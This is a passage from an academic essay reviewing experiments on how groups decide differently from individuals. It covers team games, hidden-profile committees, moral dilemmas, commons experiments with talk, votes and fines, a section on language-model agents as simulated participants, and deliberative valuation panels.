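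A team that accepts a meagre offer is probably giving less weight to fairness, which is a change of standard, but a team that makes one may only have a different premise, such as an expectation that the other side will accept. The dictator game removes that complication because the second player has no say in how the first divides the money. Cason and Mui found in 1997 that the member who cared more about others tended to dominate the team's choice in this game, whereas teams that simply cared less about fairness should keep more. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, the experimenter increases it, and the second player decides how much to give back. Cox found that teams returned significantly less than individuals did in this game, a result closer to Bornstein and Yaniv's.

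In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals and concluded that groups are more likely to choose as standard game theory predicts. The usual predictions assume that players want as much money as possible and reason well about how to get it. Groups could therefore match them more often because they care less about other people or because they understand the game better.

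Kocher and Sutter used a guessing game in which generosity hardly matters. Suppose everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero. Teams of three did no better than individuals in the first round, but they learned faster. Their advantage was a better premise about what other people would guess. In auctions run by Cox and Hayne, however, groups bid less rationally than individuals in two of the four treatments where bidders had five clues to an item's value, and no differently in the other two.

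### Who counts as "we"

Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons of how groups treat other groups and how individuals treat other individuals. All came from situations that give people reasons both to cooperate and to compete, such as a prisoner's dilemma. Groups were generally more competitive than individuals, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect.

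They explain the effect mainly by fear and greed. A frightened group expects the other side to exploit it, which is a change of premise. A greedy group wants to exploit the other side, so it has a different standard, or a different idea of whose gain matters. The reviewers found a larger effect when an experimenter had programmed the opponent to cooperate than when the opponent reciprocated. Fear can hardly explain that difference, because an opponent who always cooperates is the least frightening kind. A group can also exploit such an opponent without the retaliation it would face from one who reciprocates.

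The effect was also larger when members made one decision as a group, when participants could talk freely, and when the two sides' interests conflicted sharply. This might suggest that discussion helps members see that they do better by defecting, whatever the other side does. This explanation fits the evidence as a whole less well than fear and greed do, though neither is complete.

Team reasoning can produce the same competitiveness, depending on who belongs to the team. Suppose two groups of three play Gold and Sugden's prisoner's dilemma, and every member receives her group's payoff. If the members of one group ask what is best for the three of them, they should defect, because they each get 10 instead of 8 if the other group cooperates and 6 instead of 0 if it doesn't. If they ask what is best for all six people, both groups should cooperate. They think as "we" in both cases, but Sagoff's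 citizen would count all six people.

Members may even think that competing is right. A woman who would be ashamed to cheat a stranger for her own benefit may feel that she owes it to her teammates to win. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in 1941 that groups pursue their ends more ruthlessly than individuals do, and that individual and group morality are therefore bound to conflict. Having a rival can also make people more generous within their own group. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared a contest between two teams with a game that gave each person the same incentives but had no opposing team. Team members cooperated markedly more when they faced another team.

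### When the team's gain favours cooperation

The same pursuit of gain can make teams cooperate more than individuals if they expect to meet their opponents again. Suppose that each round of Gold and Sugden's game has a three-in-four chance of being followed by another, so that a match lasts four rounds on average. Your opponent plays a strategy known as grim trigger, cooperating until you defect and then defecting in every later round. If you always cooperate, you earn 8 a round, or 32 on average over the match. If you always defect, you earn 10 in the first round and 6 in each later one, or 28 on average. A selfish player who understands this will therefore cooperate.

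Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs and individuals play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. The pairs at first cooperated less than the individuals, in line with the discontinuity effect, but soon cooperated more. The pairs discussed the extra money that cooperation would bring and whether their opponents would see it too, but they fully expected defection towards the end.

Cooper and Kagel found in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2023) that when the number of rounds was uncertain, pairs learned to cooperate faster than individuals and cooperated more steadily. An earlier version, *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games* (2022), reports that more than half of the pairs who started out planning always to defect switched to more cooperative strategies, mostly grim trigger and a more forgiving form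 of it, and few switched back. The pairs made simple plans for the first few rounds rather than trying to plan for every possibility.

These pairs judged their options by their own earnings throughout, but they changed their premise about how the other side would respond. A researcher might have thought that groups make people greedy after seeing only the pairs' first choices, or might easily have taken them for public-spirited people after seeing only their later ones.

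It also matters whether the opponents take part in the conversation. Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, let opponents talk freely to each other in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Both pairs and individuals cooperated in 95 to 100 per cent of their opening choices. The opponents talked mostly about how much more they could earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned punishment. If one side defected early, it usually had to compensate the other before cooperation could resume. According to the review *The group discussion effect*, talk among everyone who shares a dilemma consistently increases cooperation, whereas talk inside one of two opposing groups often goes with more competition.

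### What pairs say to each other

Cooper and Kagel had earlier recorded what pairs said in a game about two firms. One firm has a market to itself and has either high or low costs, with equal probability. It chooses an output from 1 to 7. A second firm sees the output, but not the costs, and decides whether to enter the market. Entering pays only if the first firm's costs are high. The most important of the first firm's payoffs, in laboratory currency, are these:

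| First firm's costs | Output | Payoff if the second firm enters | Payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 168 | 444 |
| High | 4 | 132 | 408 |
| High | 6 | −188 | −38 |
| Low | 4 | 352 | 628 |
| Low | 6 | 316 | 592 |

A high-cost firm that ignores its opponent will choose 2, since that pays most whatever the opponent does. But choosing 2 reveals its high costs and encourages the opponent to enter. If it chooses 4 instead, it looks like a low-cost firm, so it may keep the opponent out and earn 408 rather than 168.

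In a harder version, the experimenters made entry more profitable, so that an opponent who couldn't tell the two kinds of firm apart would enter. The low-cost firm now has to set itself apart, which it can do by choosing 6, because a high-cost firm would lose money with that choice even if the opponent stayed out. The low-cost firm gives up a little profit to be recognised, but earns 592 rather than the 352 it would get if it chose 4 and the opponent entered.

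Among first-time participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, 134 played alone and 232 played in pairs who made joint decisions by instant message. In the easier version of the game, pairs were somewhat quicker than individuals to play strategically, that is, to take the opponent's likely reaction into account. Their lead shrank from 12.5 per cent in the first block of games to 4.8 per cent as pairs and individuals gained experience. In the harder version, their lead grew.

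Two people might outperform one merely because a pair is more likely to include someone who can solve the problem. In 1955 Lorge and Solomon proposed a stricter test, known as "truth wins", in which a pair should succeed whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone. If an individual has probability p of solving a problem, a pair should solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 44 per cent when p is one-quarter. Groups solving puzzles in psychology experiments usually fall short of this standard, and Cooper and Kagel's pairs also fell short in the easier version. In the harder version they generally matched it after the first block. In one block, low-cost pairs played strategically 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with a standard of 70.6 per cent, though stronger incentives could explain the difference.

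Pairs did best when they switched from the easier version of the game to the harder one. They played more strategically than pairs who had never seen the game, and beat the "truth wins" standard even after an allowance for incentives in the first two blocks. Individuals who made the same switch did worse than novices, apparently because they had learned that 4 was a good choice and were slow to unlearn it.

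Cooper and Kagel suggest that a pair can beat the standard if a problem requires two insights and each member supplies one. Suppose that each person has a 50 per cent chance of having each insight. Someone working alone solves the problem 25 per cent of the time, and the standard for a pair, which is the chance that at least one of two people working alone solves it, is 44 per cent. But if the members share their insights, the pair has a 75 per cent chance of having each one and solves the problem 56 per cent of the time. Some of the successful pairs reach a conclusion that neither member would have reached alone, even though neither member's goals have changed.

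The pairs' messages show that at first they picked the number that paid most whatever the opponent did, without considering how their choice might affect the opponent's decision. Later, many of them asked what the opponent would infer from their choice. One pair realised that everyone could tell from their choice of 2 that their costs were high. In the easier version, about 23 per cent of the pairs who tried strategic play went back to ignoring the opponent's likely reaction at their next opportunity, but none of the 27 pairs who had discussed the opponent's point of view did so. In the harder version, 29 per cent went back overall, but only one of the 15 pairs who had discussed the opponent's point of view did.

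These pairs changed their question from "which number pays best?" to "what will they think if we choose this?", and added a premise about the answer. Their options and standard stayed the same. Cooper and Kagel had no record of what people thought when they played alone, so it is harder to say whether individuals reason differently. They guess that individuals who learn to play strategically do so in the same way. The coding was also rough. Two assistants sorted the messages independently, and their codings had an average correlation of only 0.39 across 24 categories and 0.57 for the five most common.

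### Facts that only one member knows

The partners in Cooper and Kagel's study had the same information on their screens. On a hiring committee, one person may have phoned a candidate's former employer while another has read her published work. Group members tend to discuss what they all know already, even though discussion is supposed to bring their separate facts together.

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between Alice and Bruno. Every member knows all four of Bruno's strengths. Alice has six, but each member knows only a different two. If they vote without talking, they will all choose Bruno because each knows more of his strengths than of Alice's, even though their combined information favours Alice.

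If the three members then talk, and each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, the chance that someone mentions a given strength of Bruno's is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, because all three know it. The chance for one of Alice's strengths is 30 per cent, because only one member knows it. On average the committee hears 2.6 points for Bruno and 1.8 for Alice. Afterwards a typical member knows all four of Bruno's strengths and an average of 3.2 of Alice's, and still prefers Bruno.

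The "truth wins" formula also applies here. A group has more chances than one person to supply an insight that any member might have, and for the same reason it has more chances to mention what all its members know. If each committee member mentioned more than half of what she knew, the average member would leave knowing more than four of Alice's strengths.

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus asked groups of students to choose a candidate for student president. Groups usually picked the best candidate when every member had read all the information, but usually did not when the experimenters had divided it among them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had all the information, and they spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone knew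 than on facts only one member knew.

These experiments fix the question, options and standard, so discussion can change only the premises, and it changes them strikingly little. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, reviewed a broader set of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and 17,279 people. Groups that shared more information performed better under all the conditions the review compared. This is a correlation, and well-run teams might both share more and perform better for other reasons, but the experiments that divided information among members give good grounds for thinking that sharing itself helps.

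Committee members who sincerely want the best candidate can exchange reasons politely, reach agreement and still choose on much the same premises each had at the start. This is a more awkward problem than selfishness for anyone who hopes that deliberation will reveal the public interest.

### Judging a moral dilemma alone and together

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) used a design that comes close to isolating the effect of the group. Participants judged moral dilemmas privately, then discussed them in groups of four or five and reached a joint judgement, and finally judged them privately again. For each dilemma, they had to say whether it was acceptable for someone to break a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. For instance, a captain might throw one passenger overboard to keep a lifeboat afloat.

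The groups' joint judgements were more utilitarian than their members' private ones, in that the groups were more willing to accept the harmful act to benefit a greater number of people. Participants judged the same moral dilemmas in private and in groups, so a switch from thinking as consumers to thinking as citizens cannot explain the shift.

The members' second private judgements, made after the discussion, were again less utilitarian than the groups'. This counts against the explanation that the groups changed their standard, giving more weight to numbers and less to the rule, because members convinced by a new argument should still have accepted it when they were alone. The researchers suggest that deciding together temporarily makes it less distressing to approve of breaking a rule. In a second experiment, held online, they also measured anxiety, which fell during and after the discussion.

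Less distress could alter how strongly a person feels bound by a rule, but it isn't in itself a change of content. Another possible explanation is that the agent changed. Members may find it easier to say "We find this acceptable" than "I find this acceptable" because each carries only part of the responsibility. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires the group to have discovered a reason its members lacked.

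### Simulating groups with language models

Human groups are slow and expensive to assemble, and some researchers now use language models as substitute participants. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested how well simulated groups reproduce the outcomes of real ones. He started from online conversations in which people worked on the Wason card task, a standard test of logical reasoning. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people get this wrong. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

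Shao simulated 100 human groups, creating one model agent for each participant and giving it that person's answer from before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had said something, 51 per cent ended with all members giving the same answer. The simulated versions of those groups did so 85 per cent of the time with the model in its ordinary chat mode, and 96 per cent of the time in a mode where it reasons at length before replying.

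Counting silent participants greatly lowers the measured rate of agreement in human groups. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always spoke. When Shao counted everyone's last recorded selection, 24 per cent of all 100 human groups agreed, compared with 57 per cent when he counted only those who posted. He chose the comparison of 45 groups after seeing the results, because it was easier to interpret. A second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points, almost identical to those in the 45-group comparison.

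The simulated groups could agree more without reasoning better. In the reasoning mode, 84 per cent of them agreed on the right answer to the original puzzle. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", which kept the logic but removed the familiar answer. On this version, 25 per cent agreed on the right answer and 74 per cent on a wrong one.

He also hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, agreement on the original puzzle fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so it depended heavily on what the agents read from each other. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of the groups still agreed, all of them on the right answer. Since these agents could not have persuaded each other, they seem to have solved the puzzle separately, using knowledge that the people they stood for did not have. In the normal discussions, only 17 per cent of them kept their assigned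 answer throughout.

This is a serious limitation for studying what groups reason about, because a simulated group may start with the right answers and still work from different premises than the people it is meant to represent. We could then learn little from its agreement about how those people would have changed one another's minds. Shao's evidence comes mostly from one model and one puzzle, but Qwen3-14B, a model from another family, also agreed too often. It reached consensus in 66 per cent of all 100 groups, compared with 24 per cent for humans.

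The error may not always be in the same direction. Shao repeated the exercise with a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents changed their assigned opinions less than the students had changed theirs, and the agents' views converged less. The discussion involved only 20 people in five groups, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers could not correct a simulated group simply by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement.

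## Experiments on talking, voting and enforcement

An experimenter who compares a group with an individual changes several things at once. The group's members can talk, they reach a single decision, and that decision applies to all of them. To tell Sagoff's explanation from the Hardins', experimenters have to vary talk, votes and penalties separately. If institutions work only by changing people's incentives to cooperate, a conversation that binds nobody should make no difference, but it might make a large difference if people reason differently once they face a question together.

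### Covenants and swords in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested Hobbes's claim that agreements are only words unless somebody enforces them. Some of their groups could talk but not punish, some could punish but not talk, and some talked once and could punish afterwards.

In each round, every player divided a stock of tokens between a shared resource and a safe alternative that paid five cents a token. The resource paid well when the group used it lightly, but each token earned less as the group put in more. Players chose privately. In the groups that could only talk, players learned only the group's total, so nobody could tell who had broken an agreement. In the groups with fines, players saw each person's choice and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. Standard game theory predicts the same overuse in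 every version, because no outsider enforces the promises and players who punish others must pay to do so.

The series continued after the 1992 article, and *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) collects the results. The defection rate is the share of choices in which a player took more than the group had agreed on.

| What the group did | Tokens each | Share of maximum yield | Defection rate |
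|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | – |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talked before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Talked before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 25 | 39% before the cost of fining | – |
| Talked once, then used fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | – |
| Agreed on shares and set their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
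| Could have done so but made no agreement | 25 | 56% | 42% |

When players had 25 tokens each, talking raised the yield from slightly below zero to 62 per cent without changing the payoff rules. A player who broke her promise kept the gain, and nobody knew who she was. The others could only scold her by addressing the whole room, with remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", but this was often enough to make her keep the agreement again. Unless shaming counts as a penalty, enforcement alone can't explain why talking increased cooperation.

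Fines without talk raised the yield modestly, but the cost of fining wiped out the gain. After paying a fine, some players retaliated against the most restrained members, whom they suspected of having imposed it. Later experiments had similar results. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports one in which peer punishment improved neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could talk. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes another, in which players gathered tokens in a simulated landscape. Fines alone did not increase their harvests, but talk did, and the benefit lasted after the talking stopped.

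In these experiments, individuals pay to fine one another, so the results are a poor guide to parking meters and taxes, where an official collects from everyone at a known rate.

### Ostrom's challenge to Garrett Hardin

Ostrom argues that people who share a resource and are free to organise often devise their own rules and keep to them for long periods. Many policy analysts had concluded from Garrett Hardin's work that such people cannot save the resource themselves, so an outside authority has to impose rules on them. Ostrom's field evidence includes Lam's study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmers' crude systems of mud, rock and timber had higher crop yields than modern concrete and iron systems run by national agencies. Farmers may have organised themselves where the land or the neighbours were easier to work with, so this comparison isolates the effect of self-organisation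 less well than the laboratory ones do.

The experiments are stronger evidence against rule by outsiders than against what Hardin himself recommended, which was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Six groups were allowed to agree on how many tokens each member would invest and how large the fines should be. The four that reached an agreement came close to the maximum yield, without a state to help them. Hardin does seem to have underrated conscience, since the groups that could only talk also did far better than the groups that could not talk.

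But the four groups may have succeeded because groups willing to agree on fines contain more people who would have restrained themselves even without them. To test whether choosing a rule makes a difference, an experimenter has to impose the same rule on people who wanted it but did not get to choose it.

### When a computer overrides the vote

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, ran an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students sat at computers in anonymous groups of four and played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each round with a randomly chosen partner from their group. Each player got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other got 10. By the tenth round, only 7 per cent were cooperating.

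The groups then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. The fine turns the game into a risky assurance game. Cooperating gains a player 2 points if her partner cooperates and loses her 30 if he doesn't, so it raises her expected score only if she is more than about 94 per cent sure he will cooperate.

After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If it ignored the vote, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. Everyone then learned whether there was a fine and whether the vote or the computer had settled the matter. In the next round, players who faced the fine cooperated at these rates:

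| | The group's vote brought in the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of choosing, because groups that vote for a fine contain more of its supporters. The top row compares supporters only with other supporters, and the gap is still 24 percentage points.

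Groups that voted the fine in cooperated 55 points more than groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 4 of those points to the larger number of supporters, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the fact that the group had chosen it. So the Hardins' mechanism accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. It cannot explain the 14 points, because the payoffs were identical however the fine came about. Deliberation cannot explain them either, since the players never discussed the fine.

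Perhaps players learned something from the vote. If a fine passes, at least half the group must have wanted it, so each member has some reason to expect cooperation. The researchers tested this with 148 more students, who learned whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, supporters who knew that at least two members had voted for it cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time. That is much closer to the original 58 per cent than to 82 per cent, so the researchers attributed only about a fifth of the gap to information. Supporters who heard that *at most* two had voted for the fine cooperated just as often.

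This test controls for what players knew about the votes, but they may still have expected different things of one another. Someone who thinks "we chose this" may expect the others to treat the fine as a signal to start cooperating, and such a signal is valuable in a game that requires 94 per cent confidence. The researchers suggest that the choice may have worked as a coordination device or strengthened a norm of cooperation. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, gives the signal explanation some support. It confirms the effect in the 2010 data but finds none in a task where people's pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If choosing a rule made people feel bound by it, they should have responded to it in that task too. A null result from a different task is weak evidence, but it fits a change in expectations better than a new sense of duty.

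Vogel thinks that a joint decision creates an obligation to the others, which fits poorly with how the players who voted against the fine behaved. In the first round after the vote, they cooperated no more when their group had chosen the fine than when the computer had. They did cooperate more in several later rounds, partly because by then they had met supporters of the fine who were cooperating.

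### Silent votes on behalf of later players

In both of these games, everyone in the group gains if everyone cooperates. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which the benefits go to other people. A group of five, called a generation, shares a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If the five take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. Each generation has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, which cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

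When members decided individually, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer, a fair share of the 50. But of the 18 pools whose games went on to a second generation, only 4 survived the first, and none lasted to the fourth. The researchers then had each member vote for an amount and gave everyone the median, the middle of the five votes. All 20 pools lasted as long as their games did, and 88 per cent of the players voted for 10 or fewer.

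The median rule would have produced most of this improvement even if nobody had changed her mind. Suppose cooperators always choose 10 and everyone else chooses 20. When members decide individually, one person who takes 20 exhausts the pool, so all five have to cooperate. If 68 per cent of people are cooperators, a random group of five will save the pool about 15 per cent of the time. Under the median rule, three cooperators are enough, so the same people would save it 81 per cent of the time. With 88 per cent cooperators, that figure rises to nearly 99 per cent.

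Hauser and colleagues explain the rise from 68 to 88 per cent by reassurance. Some people will restrain themselves only if they know that others won't take advantage of them, and a binding vote guarantees that. Voters also give up less on average by choosing restraint. Without a vote, a player who takes 10 units instead of 20 always gives up 10, but a player who *votes* for 10 gives them up only if the other four are split two against two. When 88 per cent cooperate, this happens about 7 per cent of the time. Some of the extra cooperators may have been people who like to do right when they have little to lose by it.

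The result is strong evidence against the selfish version of the Hardins' explanation. Nobody in a generation gains by saving the pool, so selfish voters would take all 100 units and divide them. The result does not count against Lewinsohn-Zamir's account, in which voters already care about other people. The 68 per cent who held back without a vote closely resemble those voters. Sagoff can reply that taking from a common pool is a public question however people decide it, so these players may have been reasoning as citizens all along.

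If cooperation rises with a silent, binding vote, the rise doesn't require deliberation. The vote does have to bind everyone, though. In another 20 games, three members were bound by the median of their own votes, while the other two never learned the result and took what they liked. If the three voters take 10 units each, the pool is lost when the other two take more than 20 between them, which happens if one takes 20 and the other takes anything. The researchers simulated 10,000 pools by drawing repeatedly on the participants' decisions. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of the pools survived under full voting, but only 1.5 per cent under partial voting. The researchers compare partial voting to the Kyoto protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries.

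The full vote was fairly robust to harsher conditions. Lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points made a pool about 5 points less likely to survive. Lowering the amount that a generation could safely take by 10 units made survival about 15 points less likely. So voters restrain themselves somewhat less when they have to give up more to do it, as people with mixed motives would.

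### How much talk helps, and why

Ostrom's results on talk are typical. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 comparisons and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Whether people talked before or during a repeated game made no significant difference. Talk helped more in larger groups, which is surprising if, as Hume thought, promises work best between a few people who can watch one another.

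Researchers agree much less about why talk has this effect. Ostrom (2009), in *Analyzing Collective Action*, calls the effect a major puzzle for game theory and lists several proposed explanations. People may use talk to persuade one another that they ought to put the group first. Talk may also create solidarity, or make people trust one another's promises, especially if they can see one another's faces. *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas* likewise treats talk as interacting with group identity, norms and trust. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, a study of 216 villagers, still described the exact mechanisms as largely unclear.

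Moral persuasion would change the standard people apply, and solidarity might lead them to ask what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. But trust in promises changes only a premise about what the others will do. A defender of the Hardins can therefore reply that people ask the same question before and after a discussion, and are only more confident afterwards that the others will keep their promises.

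This reply is enough in an assurance game, because talk can lead a player to expect cooperation from her partner without changing what she wants. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* reports an experiment with one such game, the Stag Hunt.

In Ostrom's commons game, by contrast, the resource pays more per token when other people hold back, so a selfish player who believes their promises has a reason to put in *more*. Players in the silent groups behaved similarly, investing more after rounds in which the resource had paid well. Expectations can explain why talk reduced overuse only if people want to hold back when others do, out of fairness or a wish to keep their word. This explanation defends Lewinsohn-Zamir's position but drops the assumption that players are purely selfish. The exception is a repeated game, where even a selfish player may have reason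 to keep an agreement until the last round.

Some evidence is hard to explain by a simple appeal to expectations. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some kinds of communication did not help them cooperate, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action, even though commitment should make other people's behaviour more predictable than talk does. Perhaps a player who has committed to cooperating can no longer threaten to retaliate, so her partner risks less by exploiting her.

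Records of what people said would not settle whether they reasoned as a team. According to Ostrom, players used their discussions to work out which joint strategy would earn the most and then agreed on what each should invest. This closely resembles team reasoning, but individuals who only wanted to know what to expect from one another might have the same conversation.

Researchers could measure expectations directly by asking each player to predict what the others will take and paying her for accuracy. They could then compare players who have talked with silent players who make equally hopeful predictions. To get enough silent players with hopeful predictions, they could show some of them truthful records of earlier groups that cooperated. If talk increases cooperation only by raising expectations, the two sets of players should cooperate equally often.

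A stronger test would make other people's behaviour irrelevant. Five people could discuss Hauser's game, and then each could manage a separate pool alone, deciding how much to leave for strangers who come later. Nobody else could exhaust a player's pool or exploit her restraint, so she would need no reassurance. The strangers would have taken no part in the discussion, so loyalty to her group would give her little reason to leave more for them. If people who had talked still left more than people who had sat in silence, the discussion would probably have changed their standard. If they left no more, but talk still raised cooperation when five people shared a pool, the defenders of the Hardins would have good grounds for saying that talk had only changed what people expected of one another.

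## Field evidence from valuation panels and a central bank committee

The players in these games knew the payoff of every choice, but people discussing the future of a river usually don't know what each option would bring, and they may not even agree on what the river is for. Researchers have also studied panels of residents who judge the value of parts of their environment, much like the jury-like methods Sagoff proposed. If the members answer alone as well as together, researchers can compare the group's conclusion with its members' separate views.

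### Seven groups and their consensus

Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation*, compared individual and group preferences in seven groups. The groups valued ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water and flood protection. Members stated their own preferences, held a structured discussion, reached a group consensus, and then stated their own preferences again.

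To tell whether discussion made a difference, a researcher needs to know what result the members' initial answers would have produced without it, which depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose three members of a group of five rank clean water first, flood protection second and fishing third, while the other two rank flood protection first, fishing second and clean water third. Clean water beats each of the others by three votes to two. But if a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, flood protection wins by 7 points to clean water's 6. If the group chose flood protection, a researcher who looked only at majority votes might think that discussion had changed the result, even if no member's ranking had changed.

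Murphy and colleagues therefore tried a variety of rules. In five of the seven groups, none of the rules could have predicted the consensus from the members' first answers. But rules based on overall rankings or on broad consent could reconstruct it from their second answers. The researchers conclude that members' preferences changed during the discussion.

Five out of seven is a striking result, but seven groups is a small sample. If these groups were a random sample of similar groups, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent. People also tend to answer a questionnaire slightly differently the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. A comparison group that answered twice without discussion would show how much of the mismatch this explains.

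The members also knew their group's decision when they gave their second answers. Some may have repeated it out of loyalty or to avoid seeming inconsistent, so the match between the consensus and the second answers is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears. People don't always repeat their group's decision, though. In Keshmirian's experiment, people who judged moral dilemmas moved away from their group's view once they were alone again.

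Most members said that their preferences had not substantially changed. If Murphy and colleagues are right that those preferences had, asking people whether a meeting changed their minds is a poor way to find out. Members were more satisfied with the result when they felt that the others had heard them and that they had influenced it. Mavrommati, Borsuk and Howarth (2017), in *A novel deliberative multicriteria evaluation approach to ecosystem service valuation*, also report that most of their participants felt heard and influential. These feelings are a good reason to hold such meetings, but people can have them even when the group reasons badly.

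A change in preferences could come from new premises or from a new standard. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) describes groups that debated numerical questions with right answers. None of seven simple rules for combining the members' first estimates could explain the groups' consensus, which was significantly more accurate than the results of all seven. Participants said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. Since these questions did not depend on anyone's values, a group's consensus can differ from what the aggregation rules predict just because its members learn facts.

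### Deciding by consent

Howarth and Wilson's theory of groups that decide by consent draws partly on cooperative game theory, which studies the agreements people can reach when they can bargain and make commitments. Their theory can explain a difference between a group and its members even if nobody's values change.

Suppose restoring a marsh is worth £60 to each of two villagers, but would flood a third villager's field and cost him £80. A cost-benefit analyst adds these up, gets a net benefit of £40 and recommends the project. If everyone has to consent, the third villager will refuse unless the others compensate him. If they each paid him £45, they would each be £15 better off and he would be £10 better off. All three value the marsh as they did before, but they now ask which terms everyone could accept, and they have an option that no villager had alone.

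Murphy and colleagues also tested consent-based rules, which fitted only the second set of answers. So the decision rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the groups bargained in a way that none of the tested rules captured.

*Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice* (Spash, 2007), a review of studies that combine discussion with pricing, cites Ward's warning that pushing for consensus can be coercive and that a failure to agree can be an important fact about a community. A researcher who needs one answer per group has a reason to overlook any coercion or disagreement.

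### Ranking a lagoon's benefits in two ways

Sy, Figuières and colleagues (2021), in *Valuation of Ecosystem Services and Social Choice*, fixed the rules in advance. They invited residents to workshops on the Palavas lagoons, near Montpellier. After about an hour of lectures by experts, each participant filled in a questionnaire alone, valuing 20 ecosystem services. Small groups then discussed the services and filled in the same questionnaire together. The lectures can't explain why the groups' answers differed from the individual ones, because they came before both. However, the experts also answered questions during the discussions, which might explain some of the difference.

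Everyone used two methods. In the ranking method, they ranked the six services they thought most important, and the researchers added up the scores. In the grading method, known as majority judgement, they gave each service one of five grades, from "high priority" to "not a priority", and the researchers took the median. The table shows how many of each group's final six services had changed rank.

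| Group | Members | Moved under the ranking method | Moved under the grading method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 31 | 25 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

Discussion seems to have changed more than two-thirds of the ranks under the ranking method but less than a third under majority judgement, although the same people took part in both exercises. Sy and colleagues suggest that majority judgement leaves less for discussion to change because its inventors designed it to find consensus. Another likely reason is that it has only five grades, so many services can tie, and in two of the groups all six did. The ranking method can be too sensitive in a group of five, where one person who moves a favourite up a few places can reorder the whole list.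 A claim that deliberation changed a group's priorities "a lot" therefore means little unless the researcher says how she measured them.

Sy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how individual opinions changed, because they did not ask members for their own views again afterwards. Someone who accepted her group's list may have been persuaded or may have compromised. They did notice that people who knew the lagoons well shared their knowledge with the others, which would have changed the premises.

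They also left out two of the original eight groups because these did not reach a consensus. One of the two had voted instead, saying it wanted to finish faster. The results therefore describe only groups that were willing and able to agree, and may overstate how well discussion works in general.

### Choosing for the community, then choosing together

Spash describes a study of water quality by Alvarez-Farizo and Hanley that goes some way towards separating the effect of people's role from the effect of the group. Two groups of twelve people met three times, a few days apart:

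- In the first session, they chose among options individually, from a self-interested point of view.
- In the second, they discussed what would be good and fair, then chose individually and confidentially on behalf of the community, including future generations.
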